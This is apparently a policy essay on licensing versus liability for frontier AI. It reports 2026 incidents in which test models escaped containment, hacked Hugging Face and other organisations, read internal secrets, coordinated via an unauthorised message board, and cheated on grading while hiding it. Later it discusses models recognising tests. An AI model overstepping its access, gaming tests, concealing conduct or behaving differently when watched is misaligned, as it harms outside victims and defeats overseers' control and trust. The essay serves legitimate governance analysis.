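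*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that researchers with links to hostile states routinely get around its access controls, but it did not conclude that an attack was imminent. Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years.

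### Hacking and loss of control

The clearest recent jump in capability is in hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder one, called Zero Energy, in every run they completed. It had stronger defences, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

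GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the model because its safeguards were switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. But the result fits a longer trend. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that pace.

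Hacking has not yet caused harm on the scale of a pandemic. The 2017 Russian attack NotPetya, probably the most expensive so far, cost about $10 billion by the US government's estimate. An attack that shut down several power grids for weeks could be far worse, but a model's ability to break into one simulated company does not show that it could carry out such an attack.

The evidence on loss of control is newer. In several incidents in 2026, including one in July that involved the AI platform Hugging Face, models given a hacking test went beyond it, and some attacked real targets. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this behaviour safely by having other AI models simulate the outside world. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models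 did. In September Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from its own models' misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after such incidents. The incidents show that developers cannot always keep a model within its instructions, even during testing, though a model that breaks the rules to finish a test is still a long way from one that escapes human control altogether.

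### The case that AI is a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), present the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world through people and institutions, over decades, and think people can stay in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

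They separate three stages. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, will not let an AI system prescribe drugs just because it did well on an exam. Most of the harm a model will do depends on where and how people deploy it, so tests of the model reveal little about that harm.

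Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to loss of control. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They reply that a company would not give a system that much power until it had proved reliable in less important jobs, where a system that interpreted its instructions so literally would have failed early.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model. A model has no information about whether the persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can detect that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them. They think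 restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society more fragile if the restrictions failed.

This argument is persuasive about accidents. The FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration already control some of the most dangerous uses of software, and companies have their own reasons to go slowly when an error could kill a customer. The argument is much less persuasive about misuse, because one terrorist group with one capable model is enough to cause the harm, whether or not hospitals and law firms have adopted AI. Downstream defences also vary greatly in quality. A software company can send out a fix within hours, but the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That was very fast for a vaccine, yet well over a million people died in the meantime.

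The 2026 incidents also weaken the argument about loss of control, because the models attacked real targets during testing, before any hospital or bank had decided to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the process should work this way, since small failures give developers an early warning. That reply is fair as long as the early failures are small.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, warned supporters against treating the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as confirmation of the thesis, because one product should not much change anyone's view of where AI is going. By the same standard, one spectacular hacking test does not refute the thesis. Narayanan also takes catastrophe seriously. His talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the paper of the same name, makes society's preparedness for catastrophic risks one of its four main questions.

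The evidence is enough to support premise 1. AI already saves trained biologists time on relevant work, and its help to novices is probably growing. But the trials don't measure the probability of catastrophe, so someone could accept every result above and still think that probability is tiny.

### Shavell's four conditions

Even if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, it would not need prior approval if the threat of paying for the damage made developers careful enough. The case for liability depends on this deterrence rather than on compensation, because money cannot bring back people who die in a pandemic.

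Economists usually approach the question through Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

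If a company understands its own activity better than officials do, it is usually better to hold the company liable for accidents and let it work out how to avoid them. Businesses clearly understand their own spreadsheets better, since an official cannot know what each of millions of them is calculating. This is less true of reactor operators, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied similar machines for decades and has inspectors at every plant. An AI developer knows its own model better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But its knowledge has limits, for Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos Preview could significantly help someone with basic training to make a known weapon. Governments also know things about weapons and enemies that companies do not. The British institute, for example, consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when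 it built its simulated networks.

The case for regulation is stronger when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, since a company that a smaller accident would already bankrupt has too little reason to prevent a larger one. Shavell discusses this as the *judgment-proof problem* in a later survey of accident law. Spreadsheet errors rarely raise the problem, because most of them cost one business a limited amount. A reactor accident can raise it, as the estimate of about $190 billion for Fukushima shows. An AI-assisted pandemic would raise it for any company in the world.

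The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company that expects to escape one. Someone with faulty spreadsheet software knows who made it, though the licence may limit the claim. After a meltdown everybody knows which plant was responsible, but a person who develops cancer twenty years later can rarely prove that radiation from the plant caused it. If attackers used a frontier AI model to help them start a pandemic, the victims might never learn that the model was involved. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. Even if investigators caught the attackers and found their chat records, the developer could argue that the attackers were responsible, or that they could have got the same help from another company's model.

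Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. A regulator can afford to check 94 nuclear reactors, though it would be absurd to check every spreadsheet. Few companies develop frontier AI, so checking them would be affordable too, provided the law does not also cover thousands of smaller developers.

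Shavell concluded that societies choose fairly sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and regulating activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. For frontier AI, the four conditions favor different systems for different harms. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the customer can identify the company, the company can pay, and a regulator would have little to add. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the company probably cannot pay and may never face a suit. This supports applying ordinary software law to most of what a model does and requiring prior approval to guard against a small number of extreme dangers.

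### An illustration of the shortfall

Some invented numbers show how large the gap in deterrence could be. Suppose a pandemic would cost $16 trillion, which is roughly what the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States. Suppose the AI company that helped to cause it is worth $1.75 trillion. If a court took everything, the company would pay

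$1.75 trillion ÷ $16 trillion ≈ 11 percent

of the harm. Now suppose the company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing such a pandemic, and that a precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve the chance. The precaution is worth

0.0005 × $16 trillion = $8 billion a year

to society, four times its cost. But it reduces the company's own expected loss by only

0.0005 × $1.75 trillion = $875 million a year.

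A company that cared only about money would not take the precaution. If victims also had only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, the saving would fall to about $219 million, and the company would expect to pay for less than 3 percent of the harm it risked.

The company in this example is worth $1.75 trillion. A start-up worth $5 billion could pay for only about 0.03 percent of the harm. In a smaller disaster, such as a $100 billion cyberattack, the larger company could pay for all the harm, so liability would give it about the right incentive if the victims were sure to win.

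Real managers care about more than money, and they and their families could die in a pandemic too. Employees may also refuse to release something they think is dangerous. These motives narrow the gap, but they come from conscience and self-preservation, and the threat of a lawsuit adds little to them.

### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

Supporters of liability have proposed several ways to close the gap, including compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies as they inspect nuclear plants. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout draws on nuclear power to propose that frontier developers have strict but limited liability for catastrophic events and be required to insure against it. Trout presents this as a supplement to regulation.

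But insurers can pay only so much too. The $16 billion available after an American reactor accident under the Price-Anderson system would cover 0.1 percent of a $16 trillion loss. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion in capital in 2025, which would cover about 4 percent. An insurer whose policy stops at $10 billion has no financial reason to worry about losses above that amount, so private insurance would help with moderate disasters and do little about the largest.

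In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout therefore suggests that the government should insure the remainder and charge developers for the risk. In the illustration, the company leaves $14.25 trillion of the possible loss unpaid, so a fair charge would be 0.001 × $14.25 trillion, or $14.25 billion a year. The $2 billion precaution would halve that charge, so the company would take it. In theory, this closes the whole gap. But an official would have to estimate each model's risk and confirm that the precaution halved it, which is much of the work that a licensing authority would do.

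*Strict liability* means that a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which would make developers strictly liable. Victims would not have to prove what a careful AI company would have done, which is hard when the technology is so new, but the company would have no more money to pay them.

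Strict liability may even weaken a company's incentive to take a particular precaution if the company cannot pay in full. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing. If courts always recognised negligence, the company in the illustration would avoid its entire expected liability of $1.75 billion a year by taking the precaution. Under strict liability it would save only $875 million, because it would still have to pay for pandemics that the precaution failed to prevent. Strict liability therefore deters better here only if victims would have less than a 50% chance of proving negligence. That may well be the case with AI, but under either rule the company would save less than the $2 billion that the precaution costs.

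Weil's most original proposal deals directly with the inability to pay. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. Suppose a failure causes $100 million of damage, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would instead have caused the $16 trillion disaster. The extra award should be

0.0001 × $14.25 trillion = $1.425 billion,

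which a large company can pay. If near misses like this are common enough, the company feels the full cost of the risk long before any catastrophe.

American law would have to change for this to work. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. That would limit the award here to $900 million, about 63 percent of the right amount. Someone would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, which a jury is badly placed to do. Companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses, as Texas A&M did with its laboratory infection, so the scheme would need an enforced duty to report them. The scheme would be least useful against misuse, because a terrorist group might succeed without a near miss first.

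A regulator avoids the problem of ability to pay by acting on the missing precaution rather than waiting for the harm. It can refuse to approve the model until the company has spent the $2 billion, or impose a slightly larger fine, which the company can afford. But the regulator has to know that the precaution is worthwhile, and it will sometimes be wrong. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that it is therefore generally best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator requires the precautions it knows about, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company some reason to look for the ones the regulator has missed. A law that protected licensed developers from lawsuits would remove that incentive.

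## Where the danger arises: the laboratory, the model or the use

A regulator that wants AI companies to take a precaution has to decide who must take it and when. The operator of a nuclear plant must take precautions before loading fuel, because a meltdown starts in the reactor. A biology laboratory must take them before anyone opens a vial of pathogens. Premise 3 is that the danger of frontier AI also arises at an identifiable place and stage, where a government could require a licence. IBM's view in 2023 was that the danger instead arises wherever somebody uses AI.

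### Four things the law could regulate

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI from helping anyone break into a power company's computers. It could write rules for any of four things:

- *The company.* Any firm that spends enough on AI development has to report its riskiest work to the government, whatever models it makes.
- *The site or activity of development.* Anyone who trains or tests very capable models has to contain them, watch what they do and report escapes.
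- *The model.* A developer has to test each new model's hacking ability, and may not release a model that is too good at it.
- *The use.* Nobody may use AI to break into a power company, and a power company that uses AI has to keep it away from critical controls.

Rules on the company or on development apply before anyone knows what the next model can do. Rules on the model usually take effect at release, and rules on use apply only once someone is using the model.

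A law can also use one of the four to decide whom it covers and another to decide what they must do. For instance, it could cover every company that has trained a model above a compute threshold, then regulate how those companies vet their staff.

### The generality objection

Most uses of a general-purpose tool are harmless. A model gives the same answer about growing bacteria to a medical student and to a poisoner, so a rule on the model has to allow or refuse both, while a rule on use can punish only the poisoner.

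The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues for regulating AI according to how it is used. It compares AI with electricity, which is also dangerous and also has countless uses. If a government in 1900 had told a Department of Electricity to write one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters, the article argues, the task would have been hopelessly complex. Instead, building codes cover wiring and product safety rules cover toasters. The article contrasts this with the Atomic Energy Commission, which supervised every use of atomic energy, and notes that many energy analysts blame such centralised authority for the slowdown in new American reactors. It also criticises governments for letting Uber ignore taxi licensing laws because it was a "tech company", and it wants firms that use AI to obey the same rules as everyone else in their industry.

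The objection is persuasive against a single agency for all uses of AI, but few advocates of frontier licensing want one. The electricity comparison also leaves out the power stations. A toaster meets the same safety standard whether its power is nuclear or wind, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still licenses the reactor, because a reactor can hurt people who never use its electricity. Someone who accepts the comparison can therefore still want a licence for the places where companies train and test frontier models. The case for such a licence depends on whether those places are dangerous in themselves. The article mostly assumes they are not, and attributes fears of malevolent superintelligence to science fiction.

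In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company and raise further problems with rules on uses. Some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, would form while the developer trains the model. A customer could hardly detect such a tendency, and might be its victim.

The other problem with rules on uses is the burden of compliance. They leave developers alone but affect far more people. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies whose AI materially affected people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

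### From the model to the company

Rules on models have a different weakness, because it is hard to say which models they should cover. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That year OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, but it beat many frontier models at writing code.

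Even counting the operations is difficult, because lawmakers must decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation that produced the training data. If the law instead covered models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method. It might also own a model that plans well but has no secret data about pathogens, and a weaker planner that has this data. Each model might be fairly safe alone but unsafe when used with the other.

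Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want the law to cover large developers, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. They compare these firms to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI service used by hundreds of millions of people is like the bank's product because it depends on the company's continuing vigilance against new attacks. Covering the company also avoids arguments about when an altered model counts as a new one. The company would report, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its models, released or not.

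Deciding to regulate the company does not settle how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from compulsory disclosure to something like nuclear regulation, including licences for particular sites, constant inspection and security clearances for staff. They take no position on where in that range the law should be.

A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law. A more serious problem is that spending may soon stop indicating how dangerous a model is. If models well behind the frontier become able to help with biological weapons, many of their makers will spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and warn that strict limits on who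 may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested several models on a set of difficult hacking problems. It switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and placed the models in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

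| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The models' activity crashes an internal system. Staff rebuild it and restart the tests, and the models get out again |
| From 10 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
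| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity, and staff connect it to Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and stopped it on its own systems. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already started to reconstruct what happened (OpenAI, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had also gone to the police.

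The intrusion was serious, though its consequences were limited. Constantin writes that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Much of this took 13 hours. The models also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert, and got into a few accounts at other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

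The models were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the answers but believed the grading would also check how they had found them. The grading did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. At a Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter of METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 copies of its models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them shared information on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. They also spent days trying to hide their cheating.

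Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a search through 141,006 test runs that found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

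A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left these models connected to the internet, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's instructions had told them they had no internet access. At first, all three models mistook the real targets for part of the exercise. The oldest kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

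On 5 August Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called this the third such disclosure in recent weeks.

### Why the stage matters

All these models did their damage before or apart from any release. A rule on products would not have covered the model mainly responsible at OpenAI, which was never for sale, and a rule on uses would have had no customer to restrain. Constantin reports that Europe's rules on reporting AI incidents may not cover models used only internally. Booth adds that American law did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, because state reporting laws cover only much more serious incidents, and that no law governs the security of models in internal use.

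A rule on models could even have made such an incident more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring how well their models could hack, which a government would require before approving a release. Safety tests can themselves cause accidents, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor exploded during one. If the law requires dangerous tests but not safe conditions for them, companies will run more dangerous tests.

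Laboratory rules, by contrast, apply while the work is going on. The Select Agent Program requires laboratories to report escapes immediately, even those inside the building. A similar rule would have made OpenAI report in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nuclear rules would have helped with the alert of 27 June. If a required safeguard at a reactor fails and isn't repaired by the deadline, the operator has to shut the reactor down, so the decision isn't left to whoever is on call that night.

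Such rules might not have been enough. OpenAI had built barriers around its test, but the models found flaws that nobody knew about. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". But Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety scientist who used to audit systems of the kind found in nuclear plants, pointed out that the test environment was connected to a service for downloading software, so it was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. An AI company could do the same for its most dangerous tests, though this would make them somewhat slower and less realistic.

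The Anthropic cases show that a licence for a site would be too narrow. Anthropic's models misbehaved while working in an environment that another firm had built. A developer may train a model in one data centre and test it in another, or hire a contractor to test it. Unlike a nuclear licence, a rule for AI would have to cover the activity wherever it takes place, as the Select Agent Program does when it requires approval for each transfer to another laboratory. A rule on large companies could do this too if it made them responsible for their contractors.

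### Two readings of the incident

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks AI companies are getting away with conduct that would cause an outcry in virology. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's events in AI as a satire about virology laboratories. A new virus leaks from Lab 1 and infects a competing laboratory. Lab 2 finds that its viruses have been leaking too, and the owners assure everybody that safety comes first. Rasmussen suggests that an ordinary person who heard this would soon ask why the laboratories were regulating themselves. Real virologists answer to their institutions and must follow local, federal and sometimes international rules.

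The satire makes a fair point about the difference in oversight, though Rasmussen overstates how well virology is overseen. Much American biosafety guidance binds only laboratories that take federal money, and Texas A&M University hid an infection that the law required it to report. The risks also differ physically, because OpenAI began stopping its test runs the day it noticed the suspicious activity, but nobody can switch off a virus that has infected someone outside the laboratory. The comparison would be closer if a model copied itself onto outside computers, which Anthropic says none of its models did in these incidents.

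Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the law professor Kate Klonick published a very different response. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the real lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. There was certainly some salesmanship in OpenAI's first statement, which called the incident "unprecedented" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, described the statement in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

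The AI Kill Switch Act fits Klonick's warning. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the incident as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill requires companies to report only events outside "structured testing", so OpenAI would not have had to report this incident.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* warns of the opposite mistake. It calls this the first publicly known case in which AI agents designed and carried out such an attack by themselves, and complains that few people seem ready to face the implications. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

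The report OpenAI published in August contains some evidence for both sides. Hundreds of agents working together to attack a real company is new and cannot be dismissed as hype. But ordinary failures allowed the attack to happen. One team saw the warning in May, and the people in charge of the July response did not grasp its significance. Nuclear and laboratory regulators have dealt with failures like this for decades, so the case for containment and reporting rules does not depend on believing that AI "went rogue".

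### What existing law offered

If a person had broken into Hugging Face this way, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case. A case involving AI agents is harder, because hacking laws usually require that someone knowingly broke in, as Hutchins pointed out, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Even if the group wins the order, it might change little, because such an order need not specify how OpenAI should contain its models.

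Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The day after the suit, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, favoured the principle "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product-liability law, and that governments could use laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected a lot of confusing case law and preferred a clear statute. He urged senators to consider strict liability where AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

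Liability would have done little about this danger. Hawley's principle makes a company pay for the damage it causes, and OpenAI's models caused fairly little. Ohm's strict liability would probably not have applied, since nobody was hurt and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid. A product-liability claim would be awkward because the company never sold the main model. Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts add punitive damages for near misses fits best. But it relies on people finding out about near misses, and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed theirs. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that companies may never report many such incidents.

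Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing company Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training and testing. The evaluations would put outsiders where these incidents began.

### Four cases under three regimes

Premise 3 is true of escapes like these, and of the theft of an unreleased model, because both start inside the developer's operations. It is less true of other dangers. The table shows what each regime would mean in four situations if a legislature applied it to AI.

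| Case | Nuclear-style licensing | Laboratory-style rules | Ordinary software law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's chatbot for patients | A licence for the model, and possibly for every hospital that runs it | The lowest level of precautions | Medical-device approval if the maker intends it for diagnosis; lawsuits after harm |
| A model in internal use | Approval before the first run, inspectors on site, reports within hours | Containment matched to the model's abilities, immediate reports of escapes | Almost no duties until an outsider suffers harm |
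| An open-weight release | Approval before release, but no single operator to inspect afterwards | Approval for each transfer, and only to registered recipients | Freedom to publish, usually without any warranty |
| A criminal using a public model | Safeguards against misuse as a condition of the developer's licence | Background checks for people who want access to the most dangerous abilities | Prosecution of the criminal; uncertain claims against the developer |

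The generality objection holds for the hospital chatbot. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, far too many to license as it licenses reactors. Approving the underlying model would not show whether the chatbot was safe. In radiotherapy, the same flaw hurt nobody in one machine but killed patients in another. The harm from a bad answer is usually limited, and the patient knows whom to sue. The hospital does need the developer's help if the fault is in the model, because the same bad advice could then appear in thousands of hospitals at once.

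Laboratory rules suit models in internal use, which includes everyday work as well as tests. Booth reports that a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from an internal version of Mythos, which is how Anthropic learned that the model had gained unauthorised access. Nuclear-style licensing would cover such a model but would be too slow, because developers keep altering their models and the NRC took 18 months over a single construction permit. Rules that work like biosafety levels could set precautions for a whole class of models in advance, and a company would move up a level when its tests showed a more dangerous ability. Such rules would have to rest on a statute, as laboratory rules do in Canada, to bind developers that do not need grants.

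Control over an open-weight model depends on the decision made before release, because thousands of people may hold copies afterwards, and revoking the developer's permission would not recover them. The laboratory rule on transfers would in practice ban open release of the most dangerous models, since a developer cannot register recipients it does not know. It would still allow open release of other models, much as anyone may buy harmless *E. coli* for a classroom. Most open models today would presumably count as harmless, and the software regime has worked well for such models.

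Criminal misuse is the hardest case for premise 3. The danger arises far from the developer, when someone with bad intentions asks a model for help with something the law already forbids. Existing law may be enough for ordinary fraud, since banks and email providers catch much of it and the police can pursue the rest, but it is not enough for a biological weapon. The developer may then be the only one able to act in time, because when a public model runs on its computers, it has a chance to refuse the request or notice a pattern. A government could not run background checks like the Select Agent Program's on every chatbot user, but it could check the much smaller number who want help with dangerous pathogens, which is roughly what GovAI's proposed biosafety certificate would do.

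## Whether the danger can be measured well enough to license

A developer may be the only one who can stop a poisoner from getting help, but a regulator still has to find out whether the developer's safeguards work. A licence needs a standard that an applicant can pass or fail. Premise 4 is that regulators can measure the danger of frontier AI well enough to set and apply such a standard.

### What each applicant can supply

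Reactor designers start from physics worked out in the 1940s. They can calculate how much heat the fuel will give off after shutdown and how much radioactive material the core will hold, which limits how bad an accident can be. They also have decades of operating data on how often pumps and valves fail.

Nobody has a theory for calculating from a model's parameters whether it could help someone make a virus, so AI developers have to find out by experiment. They run *capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, and *red-teaming*, in which people or programs attack the safeguards. They also monitor what models do in use and try to read a model's internal computations, a young field called *interpretability*. A reactor can run for 40 years under its first licence, but a frontier model often has a successor within months, so nobody has long experience with any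 one model.

Testing alone cannot show that a failure is extremely rare. If a filter blocks all of 3,000 test attacks, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of tests, or 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in a million, testers would need three million attacks without a failure, and real attackers would have to behave like the testers.

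Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 that the same problem makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of the most critical aircraft software. Aviation authorities approve such software anyway, by checking how the developer planned, tested and documented it. Regulators can therefore license a system without measuring its failure rate. But an aviation authority can compare the software with a full statement of what it should do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose model.

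### How far to trust the evaluations

An evaluation can miss a model's ability if the testers ask in the wrong way or give it too few attempts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the published history of its safety policy that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A test can also become too easy. Once a model solves nearly every task, its score no longer shows how much further its abilities go. Anthropic publishes *risk reports* every few months to assess the dangers of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have become too easy in this way.

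Trials with people are more informative but slow. The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants, and about 5 percent of those with access to AI finished the core tasks. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent reliably, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. By the time they had recruited and supervised that many people, the company would probably have released a better model.

Safeguards are somewhat easier to measure than abilities. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time an expert needed to do so for biological misuse had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A regulator could set a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand expert attack. Attacks are also getting cheaper to run. Anthropic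 aimed to build an attack method that finds at least as many weaknesses in its biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026. Red-teaming still cannot rule out weaknesses that nobody has found.

### Models that recognise a test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only during it. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

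*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time, and the weakest models about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model in each company's series did best. These figures measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted.

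Some evidence suggests that AI models can recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of a model's internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a standard coding test and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, as Anthropic found Mythos 5 sometimes did.

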